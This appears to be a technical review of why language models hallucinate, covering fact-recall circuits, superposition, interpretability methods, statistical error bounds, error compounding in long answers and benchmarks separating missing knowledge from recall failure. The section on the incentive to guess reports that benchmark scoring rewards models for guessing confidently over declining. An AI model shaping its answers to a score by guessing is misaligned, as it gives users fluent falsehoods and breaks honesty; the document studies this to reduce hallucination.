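# Mechanisms of hallucination in language models: entity recognition, competing concepts and errors in long outputs

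## What a hallucination is and how a model recalls a fact

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training stores many facts in the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a model can answer factual questions without looking anything up. Some of its answers are wrong, but these tend to read as smoothly as the correct ones.

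A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), a review, divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the model's input, as when a summary says the opposite of the article, and extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with the world. Studies of factual recall deal with extrinsic hallucinations, such as giving the wrong sport or birthplace for a person, or crediting a paper to somebody who did not write it.

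Such an error can have several causes. Training may never have supplied the fact. The model may have encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the passage it learned the fact from, but fail to recall it for the question at hand. This is a recall failure. Or the model may lack the fact and answer anyway, even though it has learned to decline in such cases. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, so telling the causes apart requires testing the model with other prompts or examining its internal state.

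Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic, provides some clear examples. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, and it continued with pickleball. In the chat format the same model apologised that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is one of the study's own authors. But when the researchers requested a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep-learning researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. If the model had no reliable answer for either man, as Lindsey and colleagues suppose, then missing knowledge cannot by itself explain why it declined for Batson and guessed for Karpathy. (If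 some other prompt drew a genuine Karpathy title out of the model, the error would count as a recall failure instead.)

Researchers call Karpathy a known entity, meaning a person, place or work about which the model can recall some facts, though not necessarily the one in question. Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known when the model gets at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown when it gets them all wrong. They acknowledge that this mislabels some entities, since a model can guess correctly about an entity it doesn't know.

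### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it gives a score to each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software then picks a token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the likeliest, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product in which every factor depends on everything before it:

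p(answer) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The model therefore says "I don't know" by generating tokens, just as it gives an answer, and has no separate channel for refusing. A refusal appears only if its first token is chosen over the first tokens of all the possible answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals very often begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so whether it refuses depends largely on the first word of its reply.

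Each token the model writes also becomes part of its input. The Batkin completion then described pickleball as a paddle sport with elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. This description is reasonably accurate but gives no information about Batkin. The token at which the model settles on one answer is called the commitment step, and the rest of the sentence has to be consistent with that answer.

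Inside the network, every token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds two updates to it:

x(after the layer) = x(before) + a + m

Here *a* is the output of attention, which consists of many units called heads that work in parallel. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, and it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. The term *m* is the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the scores for the next token.

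### One fact, step by step

To answer the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", a model has to recall "basketball". The standard account of how it does this comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) and *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023). The account is easiest to follow if the question is rephrased as the incomplete sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

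Many people are called "Michael" and many are called "Jordan", so the model needs both words to identify the man. Early attention layers therefore copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the last token of the name. Early and middle layers, chiefly their MLPs, then add many attributes at that position, such as basketball, the NBA and the Chicago Bulls. They can't add only the relevant one because information flows only forwards, and the words "plays the sport of" come later in the sentence. Those words pass information about the relation to the final position. Attention heads in later layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation from the "Jordan" position and copy it to the final position, which gives "basketball" a high score.

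Geva and colleagues tested this on about 1,200 questions each for GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they stopped the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%, which fits the idea that the relation arrives before the attribute. They also translated the vector at the name's last token into vocabulary words. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the words from GPT-J's vector included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across all names, close to half of the top 50 words were related to the subject, and cancelling the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's vector before a later head brought it to the top, so the later heads do more than pass along the most prominent word.

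Nanda and colleagues studied the lookup more closely, using 1,500 athletes from three sports and the open model Pythia 2.8B. After layer 6, they could quite easily read the athlete's sport from the last token of the name. They found that several MLP layers together put it there and that no single neuron does it alone, but they could not work out how.

Geva and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, so their account describes only successful recall. This leaves a large gap for anyone studying hallucination, and evidence about where recall breaks down has to come from other experiments.

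Later research has kept the outline of this account but complicated most of the details. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models, so the account is not limited to older models. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) showed that the last step is less selective than it first appeared. In Pythia 2.8B, some heads read attributes from the subject whatever the relation is. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, or many sports, largely regardless of the subject. No single mechanism is reliable alone, but the right answer comes out on top because both groups raise its score and their contributions add up.

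Recall also differs between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention layers contribute more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can give the right attribute. Counting the input embedding, the set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. For roughly 80% of facts, they also found a different, deeper set that was sufficient. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether a model ever uses these alternative sets in ordinary operation, but their result makes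 it hard to say that a fact is stored in one place.

### Features, interference and the tools for studying them

A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a recognisable concept, such as basketball or French text. The stronger the activity along that direction, the more the concept is present. The notion is useful but imprecise. Lindsey and colleagues call their own idea of a feature fuzzy, and people choose the labels by reading passages on which a feature is active and deciding what those passages have in common.

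Models seem to represent far more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress many features into few dimensions and watched this happen. Only as many directions can stand at right angles to each other as there are dimensions, so any further features must overlap with others. If each feature *i* has strength f_i and a direction w_i of length one, reading off feature *i* gives

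w_i · x = f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j, summed over all other features j.

Interference is the sum of what a reading of one feature picks up from other active features. For instance, five features in a plane can form a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a reading of one feature picks up about 31% of the strength of each neighbour. This is tolerable when few features are active at once, because a nonlinear step can then suppress small interference, though *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this step also shrinks the genuine values. Interference grows as a network packs more features into the same space, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). The clean demonstrations come from toy networks, so they do not establish that interference causes false answers in a large model.

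Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to pull overlapping features apart. This separately trained network approximates a vector as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, under a penalty on the number of active features. Any information the approximation leaves out is also missing from the analysis.

A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property, such as whether the answer will be right. Probes are limited because they can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used the outputs of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish five kinds of relation with 91% accuracy. They caution that their analysis explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

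Steering directly tests whether the model uses a feature. The experimenter adds the feature's direction to the residual stream (x becomes x + αd, where α sets the strength) and observes how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues chose additions about twice as large as the residual stream, and Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths well above natural levels. Steering may therefore show what a feature can do at unusually high strengths rather than what it normally does.

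Ablation instead removes a feature, neuron or component. If the model's answer doesn't change, the removed part may still have contributed to it, because other parts of the network can take over its function. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues describe are one reason to expect this.

In activation patching, the experimenter copies internal activity from one run of the model into another. Hochman and colleagues ran a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue and inserted activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates, to see which layers could process the wrong person without changing the answer from "German" to "English". The result depends on the inserted activity. In Llama, the backup routes ended near layer 14 on average when the activity came from the other person, and near layer 18 when it came from a neutral filler. Different interventions can also give conflicting results.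 In Qwen models, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention activity in a damaged run improved recall considerably, but corrupting the same activity did little to reduce it. A third method, which blocked the attention output altogether, supported the restoration result.

An attribution graph combines several of these ideas into a map of which features caused other features and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs take the attention patterns as fixed, so they cannot explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, and this is a serious omission for factual recall.

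### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model treats an unknown person or thing as known. In the Karpathy answer, for example, the name is familiar but the paper is not, and familiarity with the name suppresses the refusal. This mistake would arise at the last token of the name, where Ferrando and colleagues find features that mark an entity as known or unknown, and it would affect the start of the reply, where answering competes with declining. The opposite mistake, treating a known entity as unknown, would produce a needless refusal rather than a hallucination.

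A different proposal is that a related but wrong concept outweighs the right one inside the model. This could happen at the name's last token, if interference or a shared name brings in another subject's attributes. It could also happen at the final position, where the model adds up the contributions and a strong wrong candidate may outscore a weak right one. Chughtai and colleagues show that wrong candidates are present even when recall succeeds. Attributes of the subject that the prompt didn't request and attributes of the right type that belong to other subjects both rank high in the output. Researchers use the term "overshadowing" for cases where a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording.

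In long answers, the text a model has already written may cause it to hallucinate. An early false statement can lead to later ones that build on it, which is called snowballing. Self-conditioning is a broader effect in which having its own errors in the input makes a model more likely to err again, even if the new error is unrelated to the old ones. Neither effect requires a fault in the lookup of the later fact, because attention can carry the earlier mistake to the final position along with information from the name's last token.

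Each of these explanations has to account for something that plain ignorance does not. If the early layers have nothing to add at the name's last token, the later heads have no attribute to fetch. The heads that respond to the relation would still make sports in general more likely, and the model would write the name of some sport, much as it did for Michael Batkin. Ignorance therefore predicts a wrong answer of the right type, as does a competing concept, so we can't tell from the wrong answer alone which one caused it.

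## Mathematical arguments about why errors occur

Missing information is the easiest cause of hallucination to analyze mathematically, because it depends on the contents of the training data and not on how the network processes them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model which predicts text well must generate false statements at a certain rate, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that answer questions and can output "I don't know". They also suggested why later training fails to remove the problem.

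### Facts that appear once in training

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no one could work out from a rule or pattern. It assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model generates pieces of information about as often, on average, as they occur in real text.

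Real text continues to include facts that were not in the training data, so a calibrated model must assign some probability to statements absent from that data. It has no basis for distinguishing the true ones from the false ones, and a person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. Nearly all of this probability therefore goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate the chance that a new example contains a fact missing from the training data. If you remove one training example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data equals the share of examples whose fact occurs exactly once. That share is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact. For example, if the data contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday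 comes up only once, about 20% of further mentions would concern somebody new. A calibrated model would then get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model makes these errors about people whose birthdays it never saw. The 200 birthdays mentioned once only indicate how common such people are, and the model could memorise them all. The bound therefore doesn't cover failures to recall facts the model has learned, only errors caused by missing knowledge.

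In the version by Kalai and colleagues, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears once, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. If s = 20%, m = 364 and calibration is perfect, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

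Kalai and colleagues derive their results from a link between writing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. A simple classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability of generating it exceeds 1/w, where *w* is the number of possible falsehoods. Each falsehood that it accepts has more than a 1/w chance of appearing in the model's output, so the share of falsehoods accepted can't exceed the model's chance of generating one of them. The classifier also rejects some true statements. Calibration means that the model generates low-probability statements about as often as real text contains them, and few of those it generates can be true. Adding the two parts gives

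error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − v/w − δ

where *v* is the number of valid statements. For questions, *v* and *w* count the valid and false answers to each one.

For example, suppose that a calibrated model has learned the birthdays of 60% of the people in a quiz, has no information about the rest, and was trained only on texts that give a date. For the other 40%, the classifier can't tell true dates from false ones, so it is wrong on half of those statements, or 20% of the whole test. Doubling this gives 40%. Subtracting the correction of 2/364 (which counts "I don't know" as a second valid reply) leaves 39.5%, so the model must get at least that share of the answers wrong.

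The link with classification also covers errors that do not come from missing knowledge, so a high error rate doesn't show that a model lacked the facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model, since the two models presumably had similar training data.

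The earlier proof also defines a fact narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counts only statements that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. But the bounds show how often errors should occur and for which facts, while other impossibility proofs are much less specific. For instance, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any list of models, one can construct a task on which every model gets at least one input wrong. This doesn't give an error rate for ordinary questions.

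### The incentive to guess

These bounds apply to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can reduce hallucinations while making the model less calibrated, and the bounds don't imply that the resulting model must guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates.

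They attribute the hallucinations of finished assistants largely to scoring. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

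Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level *t*, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores −1 on average and the model does better to decline.

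The scoring argument identifies the behaviour that earns the most points, but it doesn't measure how strongly scores have shaped any particular model. A model that had fully adapted to right-or-wrong scoring would never decline, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson. The incentive was the same for Batson and Karpathy, so it can't explain why the model guessed only for Karpathy. Explaining that requires knowing how the model estimates its chances of being right.

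### Limited memory

The statistical bound doesn't easily explain why models invent papers by Karpathy either. Kalai and Vempala expect most paper titles to appear several times in training, because CVs and publication indexes repeat them. They see no statistical reason why a model must invent references, and suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. Guo and Li (2026) worked out what limited capacity implies in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*.

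In another argument, the model is a membership tester, which reads a plausible statement and scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is to belong to a set of known facts. The facts are random and make up a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, and the system has a limited number of bits of memory for each fact. Reserving probability for unseen facts was the source of error in Kalai and Vempala's proof, but this system has no reason to do so because every statement outside the set counts as false.

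Limited memory can lead a program to accept falsehoods. For example, a program that checks people's ten-digit phone numbers might have only ten bits of memory per person, while a full number takes about 33. It could store complete numbers for 30% of the people and reject every number claimed for the others. Or it could store a ten-bit checksum for everyone. It would then accept every true number, but also the roughly one in 1,024 false numbers with the same checksum, because it hasn't stored the full number to compare them with.

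Guo and Li proved that the best strategy resembles the checksum when the penalty is logarithmic, as it commonly is in training. A score of *x* costs −ln x if the statement is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false, so giving a true fact a score of zero is infinitely costly. The optimal system gives all facts the same score, gives most falsehoods zero, and gives a fraction *q* of falsehoods exactly the score it gives to facts. With *b* bits of memory per fact,

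q = 2^(−b)

Ten bits let through about 0.1% of falsehoods, and twenty bits let through about one in a million. Raising the acceptance threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes these falsehoods also excludes the facts.

Limited memory determines how many false statements a model accepts as facts, but its confidence in them also depends on how much weight training gives to true statements relative to false ones. Suppose the model has ten bits of memory per fact. If true and false statements carry equal total weight, the optimal score shared by the facts and the accepted falsehoods is 1/(1 + 1/1,024), or about 0.999. If false statements carry a thousand times as much total weight, that score drops to about 0.5.

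Guo and Li tested the theorem on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some strings outside the set scored as high as those inside it. The scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error levels. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs), and it came within 14% to 22% of the minimum. Its earlier training sped up learning but did not let it go below the minimum.

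The theorem can also model how a network recognises names, if the set contains known entities instead of facts. It then predicts that a network with little memory for names will treat some unfamiliar names as familiar, which would lead a language model to answer questions about people it has never encountered. It also predicts that stricter thresholds will reject some familiar names along with unfamiliar ones.

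The analogy doesn't apply to the Karpathy error, because Karpathy's name does belong to the set and the model was right to recognise it. The theorem also assumes that a model is equally likely to accept any false candidate. Names have a structure that random strings lack, so a real model may be more likely to accept a false name that resembles a known one. Guo and Li's networks learned from examples labelled as false, which ordinary text rarely supplies. Experiments on language models' recognition features would have to establish whether these models contain anything like a membership test for names.

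Recognising a fact also takes much less information than recalling it. In the phone example, nearly ten million wrong numbers pass the check for each person, so a program that had to produce the right number from its checksum would almost always fail.

### Compounding over a long answer

Kalai and colleagues count a whole biography as one error if it contains any falsehood, so their bounds don't show how errors build up along it. The best-known argument about this comes from Yann LeCun, a deep-learning researcher who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. If every token has an independent chance *e* of being an error, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains none is

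(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models, which write one token after another, are "doomed". He repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

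Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Writing one token at a time is not a flaw in itself. Kalai and Vempala point out that any probability distribution over whole documents can be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities, so a model with the right probabilities could write true text of any length. They acknowledge that real transformers, which have limited computing power, may still begin sentences that they can't complete truthfully.

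The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that 90% of answers contain no errors, because the subject is familiar, and that each token in the other 10% has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but about 90% of 100-token answers are now entirely correct, compared with 37% if errors were independent. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) presents a mathematical analysis suggesting that errors at different steps are correlated.

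Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors cluster at a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while the surrounding text makes the rest easy to predict. They replace LeCun's formula with

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where *k* is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens depended on distant context. If nine tokens in a hundred each have a 1% error rate and the others have none, the chance of a correct answer rises to 91%.

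But this improvement comes from fewer errors overall, not from clustering. If the average stays at 1% per token, each of the nine key tokens must be wrong about 11% of the time, and the chance of a correct answer is 35%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decline by assuming that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. This may be true of an argument that rests on a few decisions, but a biography adds new factual claims in almost every sentence. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

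Self-correction helps more directly. A model that corrects nine out of ten errors cuts its effective error rate from 1% to 0.1% per token, which raises its chance of a correct 100-token answer to about 90%. The benefit is greatest in calculations, where only the final result counts, and smaller in biographies, where a false sentence stays in the text even if the model later retracts it.

### Three meanings of accumulation

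The claim that errors accumulate in long answers can refer to three different processes. In the simplest, the error rate stays constant, and longer answers contain more errors because they make more claims. If 5% of claims are false, ten claims contain 0.5 errors on average and forty contain two. The chance of at least one error rises from 40% to 87%, even though the fortieth claim is as reliable as the first. LeCun's formula describes this process because it assumes that errors are independent, so one error doesn't make another more likely.

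Later claims may also be harder to get right. A biography might begin with a person's profession and end with minor prizes, which the model has learned less about. The error rate would then rise over the course of the answer even if all the text before each claim were true.

In the remaining process, earlier errors cause later ones. For example, a claim might have a 5% chance of being false if the preceding text is accurate, but a 20% chance if that text contains a mistake. Only this process describes snowballing and self-conditioning.

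Error counts alone often can't separate these processes. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compared the error in GPT-2's probability estimates with the amount expected if error grew at a constant rate per token. Longer sentences had more error than this, but the excess can't be snowballing because the measurement used test sentences, not GPT-2's own writing. The excess fits better with longer sentences being rarer and harder to predict.

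Errors can be more common after earlier mistakes even without snowballing. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar subjects, a token has a 10% chance of being wrong if an earlier one was wrong, compared with 1% overall, yet no error causes another. The earlier mistake only shows that the subject is unfamiliar. To isolate snowballing, an experimenter has to change the earlier text while keeping the subject and the later question the same.

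## Behavioural tests of whether the model had the fact

The birthday bound covers only errors about facts that a model never learned. Researchers can ask a model for the same fact in several ways to find out how many real errors are of this kind and how many are recall failures. These tests need only questions and answers, so they also work on commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't examine.

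### Ten questions about one fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the Wikipedia text. For example, the band Oasis (the subject) played their first gig at the Boardwalk club (the object).

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each fact:

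- Two questions test encoding. The model reads the original passage up to the point where the object would appear, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the missing object.
- Four questions test knowledge without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), and two reverse questions ask for the subject ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, and the other is more conversational.
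- Four multiple-choice questions offer answers to the previous four.

The model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The score for a question is

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out partly correct answers and refusals. A model passes a question if g is greater than 0.5. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of the two encoding questions, and as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. They run the knowledge questions both with and without thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before answering. They always test encoding without thinking, so that the model can't reason its way to a fact it hasn't stored.

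Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly in seven of eight attempts. It also passes both direct questions and one reverse question, but names Oasis in only three of eight answers to the other reverse question. The fact is encoded, since 7/8 is above 0.5, but not known, since 3/8 is below it. If thinking raises the model's accuracy above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions, the fact falls under "recall with thinking"; otherwise it is a recall failure.

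The table gives the five possible profiles and the percentage of facts in each, as measured by Calderon and colleagues.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
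| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answer without thinking, they fail to recall 25–33% of all the facts, according to the paper's introduction (its results section gives 26–34%). GPT-5.2, a later model, does slightly worse than GPT-5. It encodes 92% of the facts and fails to recall about 36% directly. On this benchmark, failure to encode facts explains only a small share of the strongest models' errors. But Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and the share may be much larger for obscure ones.

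Calderon and colleagues also conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them, but in the Gemma 3 family recall improves with size too. Direct recall rises from about 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 47% in the largest, with 27 billion. Recall failures also rise, from 13% to 32% of all facts, but a model can only fail to recall a fact that it has encoded, and encoding failures fall from 85% to 23%.

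### How the rules affect the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. These rules would produce a gap between the two rates even if all six questions were equally difficult. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41%. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the rules alone create a smaller gap than this.

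GPT-5 fails at least one knowledge question for about 35% of the facts it encodes. But it passes both direct questions for 82.9% of them, so its failure rate would be about 17% without the reverse questions. Roughly half of these failures therefore come from requiring the reverse questions. The other half are better evidence of failed recall, because the direct questions have the same answer as the encoding questions.

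When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, encoding remained close to complete in the strongest models, and recall failures still accounted for much of the error. A second grader agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Eight answers per question were enough to estimate the share of facts passed with an error of no more than about half a percentage point. The researchers also inspected 237 facts for which four leading models all failed the same question, and removed 43 as unsuitable.

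They found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. But these tests compared overall success rates, so they could miss a model that fails on some facts with one wording and on different facts with the other. Such failures would cancel out in the averages but still count against the model under the "all" rule.

The encoding test may also be too easy, because the passage can contain clues. One passage is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form. It mentions Glasgow and 1985, names three other founders, and stops just before Paterson's name. A model might produce "Bobby Paterson" because it associates him with these musicians, without having learned that he co-founded the band.

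Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers, for example by rejecting "South Africa" as the answer after a passage that mentions Johannesburg. Given the same passages, the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. A stronger model may still infer more from the same clues.

### The reversal curse

Calderon and colleagues connect the reverse questions to the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. GPT-5 passes both reverse questions for 74% of encoded facts, compared with 82.9% for the direct ones. The standard account of recall suggests that if training texts usually mention Oasis before the Boardwalk, the early layers may learn to add information about the club at the band's name but not about the band at the club's name, which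 could explain the gap.

The difference largely disappears on multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models do better on the reverse versions, and the other four do about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

That conclusion is too strong, because a multiple-choice question puts the name "Oasis" in the prompt. The model can then retrieve the Boardwalk from Oasis, in the usual direction, and match it to the question, even if training never created a link from the club to the band. Failing the reverse question still counts as a recall failure, since the model can state the fact in another context, but the missing link may also be a kind of ignorance.

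Recognition is an uncertain measure of knowledge in other ways too. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) notes that reasonable recognition tests give different results for which facts a model has available. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model for a specialised domain reduced its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice scores on two other benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. This suggests that fine-tuning can damage recall more than recognition, but the benchmarks cover different facts, so the comparison alone can't show that the model still recognised the answers it had stopped giving.

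### Thinking as an aid to recall

Models trained to think before answering recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they can't recall directly. Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It helps more with obscure facts than with popular ones, and it raises GPT-5's score by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrows the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

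None of these questions requires a chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or the intermediate text might help the model recall the stored fact directly.

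Greater variety can't be the main reason in models trained to think, because their correct answers also become more consistent. In the larger Gemma 3 models, which lack this training, a prompt to reason step by step instead made correct answers less consistent. Inference is harder to rule out. Models trained to think recover less than 20% of the facts they haven't encoded, which suggests that thinking mainly retrieves stored facts. But as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

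Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions. According to Calderon and colleagues, that study attributes the gain partly to the additional computation and partly to related facts the model generates along the way. But Gekhman and colleagues found that false intermediate facts make a false final answer more likely.

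*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and proposes teaching them to do so with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Such training can also improve recall without reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes models that rarely gave a correct answer before training but gave it reliably afterwards. The training reinforced correct answers that the models had occasionally generated themselves, so their earlier errors did not mean that they lacked the facts.

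### Errors about facts the model usually gets right

Another approach is to start with facts a model recalls reliably and look for prompts that make it fail. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three open models each question six times, after three examples with correct answers. They classified a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if all six were wrong, and left out those with mixed results.

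They then changed the prompt. Even when the new prompt told the models to be factual and precise and gave one example, the models got 4–12% of the known facts wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this prompt it answered "Arctic fox". When the prompt contained three examples with false answers, the error rate rose to 11–24%.

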